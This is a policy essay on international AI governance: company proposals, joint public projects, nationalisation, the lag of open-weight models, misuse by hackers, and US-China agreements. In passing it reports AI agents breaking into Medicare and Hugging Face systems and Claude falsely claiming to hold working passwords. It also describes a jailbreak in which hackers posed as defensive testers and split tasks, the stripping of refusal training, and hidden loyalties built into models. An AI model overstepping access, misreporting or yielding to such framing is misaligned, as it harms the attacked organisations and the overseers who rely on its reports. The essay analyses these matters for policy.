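AI developers could sign a binding agreement with governments, as some 200 clothing brands did with trade unions after a factory building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. The brands agreed to fund independent safety inspections, and the unions could take a brand to arbitration. In 2018, one brand paid $2.3 million to settle a claim. A similar agreement on AI would be most useful to countries such as Kenya, which have no other power over the developers.

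### What do the companies ask for?

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic put more modest ideas to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Amodei made three suggestions:

- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons
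- ways for states to assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments
- common tests for dangerous models, with a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents.

Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing newly discovered vulnerabilities. None of these proposals would give a company a vote. He also told the council that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

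Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested making companies share full "agent traces", the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that he told the council the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", including the gap between a few companies and everyone else. Hugging Face has an interest in openness because it hosts open models, but the break-in it suffered gives it a good reason to want the records.

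The US government rejected any global regulator. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wanted governments to build their own expertise and limit cooperation to sharing best practices. A company risks little by requesting rules that its own government has already rejected. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Sound The Alarm On AI Risks At UN* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public. They therefore had investors to reassure.

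Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told governments not to accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, because the race results from their own choices (Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*). Companies do choose how fast to go, but one that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. A rule covering all of them would remove that excuse.

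Companies' preferences for domestic regulation are easier to compare. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main policy statements of five developers. The table gives its findings on testing and release. Microsoft's statement dates from 2023, so its views may have changed.

| Company | What it proposes before a release | Could the government stop the release? | Outside checks |
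|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency tests frontier models | Yes, if the risk of catastrophe is significant | Independent assessors, with random assignment |
| OpenAI | An existing federal centre becomes the main testing body | Not addressed | Independent audits |
| Google | Developers certify their own models to a body that industry funds and government supervises | Not at its discretion | Annual audits, at first of whether the company followed its own process |
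| Microsoft | A regulator licenses models and the data centres that train them | Yes, by refusing a licence | Testing as part of licensing |
| Meta | Developers lend the government partly trained models and technical staff | No | None mentioned |

Anthropic's position has become stricter. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei no longer thinks the transparency laws he supported are enough. He wants mandatory outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, modeled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft designs before they enter service.

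Anthropic also goes furthest on international rules. It wants a standards body that can slow or pause releases, and suggests a treaty with China to slow self-improving AI, similar to the 1970s SALT agreements that limited American and Soviet missiles. Meta discusses cooperation only with the US government. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has suggested a body like the IAEA that might include China, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. An IAEA-style body would inspect OpenAI without making it a party.

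Companies have also offered to let outside evaluators work on their premises. The news agency ANI reported in September that Anthropic had committed to this on its own and that Altman had promised to match it. These evaluators could examine internal models, including the kind that caused the Medicare breach. But a company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement, and evaluators who depend on its goodwill may hesitate to criticise it. Assigning evaluators at random would help because companies could not choose lenient ones.

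### Should a company's signature come with a vote?

Bremmer and Suleyman argue that any agreement that excludes the companies with real power over AI will fail, because governments neither understand the technology nor control it. Companies do have information that governments need. Only OpenAI, for example, could search its own records for other incidents like the Medicare breach. That is a reason to consult companies or require them to disclose what they know, but it doesn't mean they must be parties to the agreement. Chemical companies helped negotiators design inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention without voting on the treaty.

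Companies can also shut down models on their own servers, which is a good reason to put duties on them directly, especially for emergencies at night when no official is awake. They don't need a vote to carry out these duties. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours because the US government had ordered it to restrict access.

Companies could use their votes to protect themselves from regulation and competition. Each of the five could press for tests that its own models already passed, or for paperwork that a smaller rival could not afford. California and New York try to spare small developers by applying their main duties only to companies with revenue of at least $500 million. Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether such thresholds free them from higher costs. An international agreement written with the five largest developers would probably favour large companies more than these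 state laws do, because start-ups would not take part in the negotiations.

The companies also disagree too much for one of them to represent the rest. If each had a veto, Meta could block the testing agency that Anthropic wants. If they voted by majority, a company's competitors could bind it, which might raise problems under competition law.

Some critics would go further and keep companies out of certain decisions. Boston Global Forum's *AI Companies and the State* (2026) accepts that companies should lead innovation but rejects "private sovereignty" over national security. It recommends government contracts with audits, incident reporting and enforceable penalties. This is sensible for a government that buys AI, but it offers nothing to countries without a contract, whose hospitals might still be harmed.

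### What would a joint public project look like?

Governments could instead develop frontier AI themselves, an idea often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Countries pooled their money at CERN because the smaller ones could not afford the largest particle accelerators alone, and each member has one vote. Frontier training is becoming similarly expensive. Belfield estimates that the largest run possible by 2030 would require hundreds of billions of dollars in investment.

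CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Publishing a model that can break into hospital networks would be disastrous. Belfield therefore considers CERN a poor comparison for AI, and thinks a joint project between the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable. A joint laboratory for safety research would avoid most of the problem, because it could publish better ways to test models without publishing the models.

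Three more detailed plans cover frontier development itself. They often refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the economically useful work that people can.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes making a single international institution the world's only lawful developer of advanced AI. Everyone else would have to keep training runs below a compute limit. The paper suggests 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the same limit as in the halt treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted two years later. Cloud providers would block larger runs. MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and build stronger ones only after proving that the earlier ones were safe. Its researchers would work in a sealed facility, perhaps in Singapore.

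The first benefits for members would be scientific and medical discoveries. *Taking control* (2023) claims that MAGIC would give the world democratic oversight of powerful AI, but that depends on voting rules that Hausenloy and colleagues don't provide. They also suggest that many countries could join the ban while only a few took part in the most advanced research. Most members would then have to trust a laboratory they could not enter. Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility aside, which is a large omission because their plan would shut down the main business of several of the world's richest companies.

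Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. Allies would share the cost and supply chips, talent and electricity. The United States would probably make the final decisions after consulting its allies. Private training would remain legal, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips first, and perhaps eventually only, to the partnership. A company could join, build smaller models or adapt the partnership's models.

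Allies could complain or leave if they disliked a decision, but the data centres would be in the United States. The F-35 programme also shows that the leading partner can push others out. Turkey had invested in the aircraft and made parts for it, but had no veto when Washington removed it from the programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system. The case for removal was reasonable, since the system might have collected information about the aircraft.

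The third plan, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is modelled on Intelsat, the satellite organisation in which countries voted according to their stake. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The organisation would own the models and pay a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI to build them. Members would need the organisation's approval for any other training run above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

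The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to all countries in good standing, meaning those that had neither trained large models without permission nor attacked members. Later investors could buy the remaining 23 percent. Votes would be proportional to equity, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

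This gives allies less protection than it seems to. Companies could buy some of the last 23 percent, but their shares would carry no votes. If companies bought all of it and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 percent, enough to reach two-thirds alone. Only the separate rule about founders would restrain it, and Forethought's draft treaty leaves that rule out. Forethought expects to have got many details wrong, and a cap on American votes would easily fix this one.

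The same plan makes the clearest offer to outsiders. It would split half of the 10 percent equally between countries and the other half by population, so Kenya would get about 0.06 percent, or $600 million for every $1 trillion the project was worth. Countries in good standing could also buy limited access to the models, and members would promise not to use AI against those countries' sovereignty, though Kenya would have no obvious way to enforce that promise.

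The United States might agree to such an arrangement. It had the technology to build a satellite network alone but chose to share it, and Forethought argues that it depends on allies more for AI than it did for satellites. The Netherlands and Japan, for example, supply essential chipmaking equipment. But adding partners would also give more people the opportunity to steal the model. Klaus Fuchs, one of the Soviet Union's most important spies in the American atomic bomb project, joined it as part of the British team.

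### What if one government took over?

Nationalisation would give one government the models, the chips and the staff. The Cairo Review separates this "hard" form from a "soft" one, in which companies stay private while the state gains control over who can use a model and when it can be released. It expects Washington to move through stages:

1. The government requires reports and tests.
2. It attaches conditions to training and release.
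3. It brings developers into classified military and intelligence work.
4. It considers ownership if those steps fail or a crisis occurs.

The June order against Fable 5 belongs to the second stage, and it did not require a change of ownership. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence. President Trump has shown interest in public stakes in AI companies. A small stake would give the public some of the profits but not necessarily any control.

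A full takeover would be difficult in the United States. Belfield thinks buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, while seizing them would provoke lawsuits and political opposition. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. Congress could authorize a president to seize AI companies, but the government would still have to pay for them, and many of the researchers might leave.

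China's government could take over a developer more easily but has less need to, because it can already steer private companies. The Cairo Review argues that a takeover might make these companies less valuable by driving away their engineers and slowing their work.

Outsiders would receive only what the owner allowed. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the American atomic bomb project, but the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war.

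The table compares the five forms of public control.

| Form | Who would own the models | Who would vote | What would happen to existing companies | What outsiders would receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI | Member states, through the laboratory | Each member equally, if it copied CERN | They could continue their own work | Published research |
| MAGIC | The consortium | Not specified | They could build specialised AI but not frontier models | A chance to join, but no set share |
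| Allied partnership | The partnership, with licensed firms holding copies | The US government would decide after consulting | They would join, or build smaller models | No set share |
| Intelsat for AGI | The international organisation | Countries, by equity | They could build models under contract or invest without votes | Limited access and a small share of profits |
| Nationalisation | One government | That government | The state would buy or seize them | Whatever the government allowed |

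### Would public control concentrate power?

Seizing power normally requires many people's cooperation. The coup that Soviet hardliners launched against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of soldiers, officials and hackers, so that a leader needs fewer people who might refuse. They worry about AI systems that obey only a few leaders, loyalties secretly built into a model, and small groups having exclusive access to the best systems.

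A national monopoly would make all of this easier, because the head of government, who already commands the army and the police, would also control the only frontier developer. Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities, and puts the national one last for avoiding misuse. The rankings are his own judgements, but this one seems right. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is some evidence for it, because if the Pentagon had owned Claude, no company could have refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans.

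But private control concentrates power too. Belfield counted only four or five technology giants, along with their partners, that could work at the frontier in 2024, so a joint project might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one. Power inside these companies can be even more concentrated. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the votes at Meta. An executive could also build a hidden loyalty into a model that the company then sold to dozens of governments that hadn't seen how it was trained.

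Internal checks on companies can fail. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after nearly all the employees threatened to leave. Whether or not the board was right, it could not enforce its decision. The employees had that influence because OpenAI needed them, and they would have less if AI did most of their work.

Private ownership also doesn't keep AI out of a government's hands. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* points out that Amodei fears a global dictatorship built on AI surveillance, yet treats the danger from China as a reason to help the US government.

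Still, concentrated power is harder to undo when a government holds it than when a company does. A government can regulate a dangerous company or break it up, but no higher authority has the same power over a government. Voters and courts can restrain it, provided it hasn't already used its AI to weaken them.

A joint project could help by requiring several governments to agree. Forethought suggests splitting the encrypted model weights among the founders, so that two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock the model. All the founders would also have kill switches for the data centres. These protections are promising but unproven. A model normally has to be decrypted to run, and half the chips would be in the United States, whose government could seize them while the model was running. The kill switches would help only if American engineers could not disable them.

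For now, several private developers under strict public supervision seem safer than one national project, because a leader who wanted to misuse AI would have to win over or coerce more people. If one company moved far ahead of the rest, that advantage would shrink, and a joint project in which several governments held real vetoes would be the better choice.

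## Can any regime reach open models, criminals and terrorists?

Governments can control what a developer publishes, but once a model's weights are public, governments can only punish misuse and help people defend themselves. In 2026 the best open-weight models were probably between four and eight months behind the best closed ones. Rules that bind only the closed developers therefore give governments months before open models catch up, and the value of those rules depends on how governments use the time.

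### How long does a lead last?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models lagged the leading model by four months on average. It combines the results of many tests into one score per model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. This method is generous to open models, which count as having caught up if they win in as few as 5 percent of simulated reruns of the scores. If the open model had to score higher, the lag would be six months.

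Even six months may be too low an estimate. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the gap is almost twice what public tests show, which would raise Epoch's estimate from four months to nearly eight. But private testers often run open models through outside hosting firms, which may make the models perform worse than they should.

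Hacking ability matters more here than a general score. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that open models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer of them. It may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

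The largest uncertainty is whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a similar result when CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was 6 to 7 months behind closed models on hacking. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so if Epoch counted from then, it matched the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview.

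Cost also affects who can use a model. AISI estimates that one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro was less capable at attacking, but a criminal with many poorly defended targets may prefer 70 attempts with it to one attempt with a Claude model for about the same money.

### Why can't anyone recall published weights?

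A developer that withdraws a model's licence still can't delete the copies other people have downloaded. AISI points out that the developer's monitoring and bans can't cover all those copies either.

A model's training to refuse harmful requests carries over to its copies, but users can reverse it. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 2 chat models for less than $200. AISI needed even less effort with V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a task but complied after a few more attempts.

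The same problem affects the software that people build around models. ARTEX is a free program that gives hacking tools to a model and splits an intrusion into tasks for several agents. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October 2026 because of misuse. Copies are still circulating, and a commercial edition now exists.

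Before publishing a model, a developer can also leave dangerous material out of its training data. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI and AISI did this for biological weapons, and their model still lacked the knowledge after considerable further training on the missing material. It could, however, use such information if someone put it in the prompt. Filtering is harder for hacking because a model needs much of the same knowledge to repair software.

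### Who has misused AI so far?

The best-known case involves a suspected state-backed group and a closed model. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few. The hackers told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a security firm, and split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. Claude also made things up, such as claiming to have passwords that didn't work.

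Critics complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let others check the story or look for the same intruders. Anthropic also gave little evidence for blaming China, which denied involvement. Some security researchers doubted that Claude had been as independent as the company claimed. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Anthropic has an interest in regulation and in selling Claude to defenders. But the report embarrassed the company, so the campaign probably happened, though the 80 to 90 percent figure is less certain.

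Other firms have since described similar campaigns. CrowdStrike, an American security company, found that a China-linked group it calls VAPOR PANDA had used ARTEX, mainly with a DeepSeek model, against more than 200 organisations from 17 October 2026. iTnews reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine of them. Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) describes state-affiliated groups that more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI, although the increase may have had other causes.

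Independent groups use the same tools. Google's researchers have seen extortion gangs use ARTEX since late August, and CrowdStrike thinks one person in China was probably behind ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial institutions. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, describes one group that worked in Chinese, one in Spanish and English, one in Indonesian and one in Russian. One of the four compromised at least 15 Argentine health care organisations. CrowdStrike could study these groups because they left their servers open to anyone, so more careful groups may be missing from the evidence.

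The four groups mostly used Claude, so keeping weights private does not prevent misuse. But it gives the developer a chance to notice misuse and close the account, as Anthropic did in 2025, which DeepSeek cannot do when someone runs its model on their own computer.

People still direct these attacks. Rohit Nambiar, a Google researcher, sees no evidence yet of hacking without a human in charge, and described the ARTEX users his team studied as unskilled. They rely on stolen passwords and unpatched software, as hackers did before. AI adds scale. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike's view that AI lets "small teams" attack many targets at once.

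The public evidence on terrorism is much thinner. According to the FBI, the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 had asked an AI chat program about explosives. He could have found such information elsewhere. No terrorist group is publicly known to have used AI to make a chemical or biological weapon, but a group that was trying would be unlikely to disclose it, so the absence of known cases is only mildly reassuring.

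### How did A.Q. Khan's network operate?

Governments have faced private proliferation before. In the early 1970s A.Q. Khan worked for a Dutch engineering firm that served Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. He copied Urenco's centrifuge designs, returned to Pakistan in 1975 and came to run the country's enrichment laboratory. He bought many of the centrifuge parts from European companies. From the late 1980s he used the same kind of suppliers to sell the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

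Libya wanted a whole enrichment plant. Khan's agent in Dubai, B.S.A. Tahir, ordered centrifuge parts from a Malaysian engineering company, which said it thought they were for the oil and gas industry. Partners in Switzerland, Germany, South Africa and Turkey worked on other pieces. In October 2003 Western governments had the ship BBC China diverted to Italy, where inspectors found thousands of the Malaysian parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its programme that December. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day.

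Khan ran a government laboratory, so he was not purely a private actor, and people still dispute how much Pakistan's leaders knew. But many of his suppliers were private, and some worked in countries with few relevant laws. Malaysia, for example, had no comprehensive law controlling such exports.

The network also traded in files. Investigators found digital designs for nuclear weapons on computers belonging to the Tinners, a Swiss family of engineers who had worked with Khan. The Swiss government destroyed the files, but nobody could be sure that no other copies existed. A stolen or published AI model is easier to use than a stolen bomb design because it requires only rented computers, not fissile material.

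### What does Resolution 1540 require?

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, binds every UN member, including those that never joined the weapons treaties. States must not help non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must make it a crime for non-state actors to produce, acquire or use such weapons, or to try. They must also secure the related materials, police their borders and control exports.

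A committee of the council's 15 members collects reports and matches states that need help with those that offer it. It can't inspect factories or punish anyone. Some governments objected that 15 countries should not make law for the rest. The resolution also doesn't cover the weapons that states hold.

About 185 of the UN's 193 members have sent the committee at least one report. That shows wide acceptance, but a report may describe a law that nobody enforces. States have generally done better at passing criminal laws than at securing materials and controlling exports, which take trained staff and money. Progress has also been slow. The United Arab Emirates, where Tahir was based, passed an export control law in 2007, and Malaysia followed in 2010. If an AI resolution took six years to reach national law, open models would have matched several generations of frontier models by then.

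### What would an AI version have to define?

Resolution 1540 could borrow its definitions from existing treaties and export lists. An AI version would have to settle three things for itself.

- **What it controls.** A list of named models would soon be out of date, and a list of capabilities would need agreed tests. It would also have to cover programs like ARTEX, which can work with many models and resemble the tools that honest security testers use.
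- **Whom it covers.** Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". That would exclude a licensed frontier developer. It might also exclude hackers who work for a government, so a separate promise between states would have to cover them.
- **What it forbids.** Nobody needs a private supply of sarin, so possession can be a crime. A ban on possessing a capable general-purpose model would turn students and small businesses into criminals.

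China's draft export rules show how hard the first definition is to write. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the ban would cover AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure or government networks. Read literally, that description includes any model good enough to test those networks for weaknesses.

A workable resolution would require every state to make its developers test powerful models before publishing them and to punish people who knowingly supply AI for attacks, but it would not restrict possession. Breaking into computers is already a crime in most countries, whatever tool the intruder uses, so the duty to test would be the main addition. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly thinks that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.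 The United States and China could agree to such a resolution without giving anything up, since neither benefits when extortion gangs get better tools.

### Should governments prevent access or prepare for it?

In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for non-proliferation, to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. They would track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft and build protections into models. Their best argument is that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, even though they were bitter rivals. They think it would be reckless to publish the weights of a model with a capability that could kill millions, because the release could not be undone.

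Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member, argued in April 2025 that non-proliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse. The cost of matching a given capability falls quickly, so governments would have to monitor more and more people to stop it from spreading. She would instead use the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", in which society prepares for what it has seen coming. For example, if AI makes it easier to design a virus, governments can improve the screening of DNA orders and the detection of outbreaks.

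In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that non-proliferation would be hard to enforce and would concentrate AI in a few companies, so that one failure or theft could do great damage. They prefer defences where the harm would occur. A request to a model for a marketing email doesn't show whether the sender is a fraudster, but an email provider can check the sender, the links and thousands of similar messages.

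Preparation has limits. Epoch's October report on the Firefox web browser found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 each. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, can respond by shipping fixes sooner, but a hospital with old equipment can't do much in six months. Henry Papadatos, who runs SaferAI, makes this point in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, noting that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week.

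Non-proliferation looks more practical than it did in 2025, because the main publishers of open-weight models have become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' offensive abilities. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy for deciding which models people may download, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). DeepSeek will test candidate models with its online filters switched off, because people who download the weights don't get those filters.

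Inc. Russia explains that DeepSeek's strictest level applies to a model that matches the leading closed models in at least one dangerous area, such as cyberattacks. DeepSeek must then show a sufficient margin of safety before publishing it. Because this standard is relative, a model that was too dangerous to publish in January could drop to a lower level by July if closed models improve, without becoming any safer. The policy, which DeepSeek can change, would therefore help preserve open models' lag behind closed ones, but it would not put a fixed limit on what the public can download.

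### What would the world lose without open models?

Open models limit the power of the companies and governments that control closed ones. When Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners in June 2026, users lost access to Fable 5 overnight. No government can do that to a model that a Kenyan ministry already has on its own computers. The ministry can also keep its data at home and adapt the model to local languages. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that open models are critical to preventing a top-down system in which a government could interfere with access to information. Cato generally opposes regulation, but the June order is a good example of the interference it fears.

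Open models also help with defence. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face hack* notes that only a few hundred approved organisations can use the most cyber-capable American models, and that nobody drawing up such a list can anticipate who will be attacked next. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself because, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*, it could not get access to frontier models that were capable enough. ORF Middle East concludes that open models may be the only realistic basis for most states' cyber defence in the near term.

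Closed developers could weaken this argument by giving poorer countries' defenders reliable access to their best models. Glasswing's expansion was a step towards this, but access that Washington or Anthropic can withdraw is a poor basis for a national defence agency's work. A ban on all open-weight models would therefore take a useful tool from the countries with the fewest alternatives, while criminals would keep the copies they already have.

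The right policy also depends on the danger. Software companies can often fix a flaw in days or weeks, so delaying a model's release by several months is useful, and wide access afterwards helps defenders too. Preparing for a pandemic takes much longer because it requires vaccines and hospital capacity. Governments therefore have a much stronger case for blocking the release of a model that gives real help with biological weapons than one that is only good at finding software flaws.

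## Why might governments not agree, and must they wait for a crisis?

The governments with the most power over AI companies see the least need for international rules, and many of the others want access to frontier AI more than they want to restrain it. A disaster would probably change some minds. But governments have sometimes acted before the worst harm, and some disasters have led to very little government action.

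### What does each government want?

The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them by passing a law, so it has little incentive to constrain them through an international agreement. Chatham House infers that it has none, which goes slightly too far, because an agreement might restrain Chinese developers, whom American law does not. But the Trump administration prefers to rely on staying ahead. It has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

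China's leaders say they want cooperation, but Chatham House thinks they cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so China presumably cares more about protecting its training methods and unpublished models. If so, it would reject the halt treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, whose inspectors would review code and data, but it might accept inspectors who only count chips.

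The US and China are already in dispute over chips, however. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November 2026, and that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. To join a scheme like Belfield's, which would reward countries that comply by giving them chips, China would have to trust the governments that are now denying it those chips.

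Middle powers such as Britain, France and Germany are counting on AI for economic growth. Chatham House argues that anxiety about access has made them less willing to adopt strict rules, and notes that France and Germany lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for the models that other products depend on. The order that switched off Fable 5 in June 2026 gave these countries another reason not to annoy Washington. Some middle powers want rules as well as access. Germany, Canada and Australia endorsed the September call for mandatory testing, although the call is not binding and they gave up little by endorsing it.

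Many poorer countries have had no part in the main AI governance initiatives. In 2024 the UN looked at the seven most important ones and found that seven states belonged to all of them and more than a hundred belonged to none. The seven states were the members of the G7, according to *Architecture Without an Architect* by Chesterman (2026), who was the principal researcher for the UN body that did the count.

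Renata Dwan, who helped negotiate the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, told Goldberg that some developing countries suspected "safety" was a way to deny them AI, and compared it to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their suspicion has some basis, since several proposals would withhold chips from countries that do not comply. Dwan sees more agreement on safety now. A country without a frontier developer gives up little by accepting limits on frontier training, but it may reasonably ask in return for access or a way to claim compensation for damage.

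Governments that want rules also lack a good place to negotiate them. The UN usually works by consensus, which tends to reduce a text to whatever the least willing member will accept. Chatham House says governments cannot agree on the risks partly because companies run most of the tests and have commercial reasons to keep the results private.

### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The two governments described the agreement in similar terms, but The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry wrote "AI" while the White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", and said both leaders had agreed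 to use that term.

Neither government publicly defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line.

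The channel could still be very useful. Suppose an American company's agent got into the network of a Chinese electricity supplier. Beijing might think it was under attack. Washington would want to assure it quickly that the intrusion was an accident, but would have to know about the intrusion first. OpenAI took almost two months to record its agent's breach of the Medicare website, and the agreement with China does not require companies to tell their governments anything. The channel would work much better if both governments required their companies to report incidents.

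The usual model is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987, which Al-Sayed (2026) discusses in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*. Officials staff the centres around the clock. Many of their messages are routine notices that arms-control agreements require, for example before certain missile launches, so nobody has to decide whether an event is too embarrassing to disclose. The AI channel has no published list of required notices.

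Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also reached an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

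VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks contains this understanding. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems. The public evidence is therefore mainly the word of one American official, Bessent. He may well be right about what the presidents said, but a future Chinese government could deny that China had agreed to anything.

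Even if both sides accept Bessent's wording, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that they have not explained what counts as "major" or how anyone would monitor compliance. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. If one approval is enough, drones could choose their own targets for the rest of the day. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement covered far less, but it was much clearer, and both governments put it in writing.

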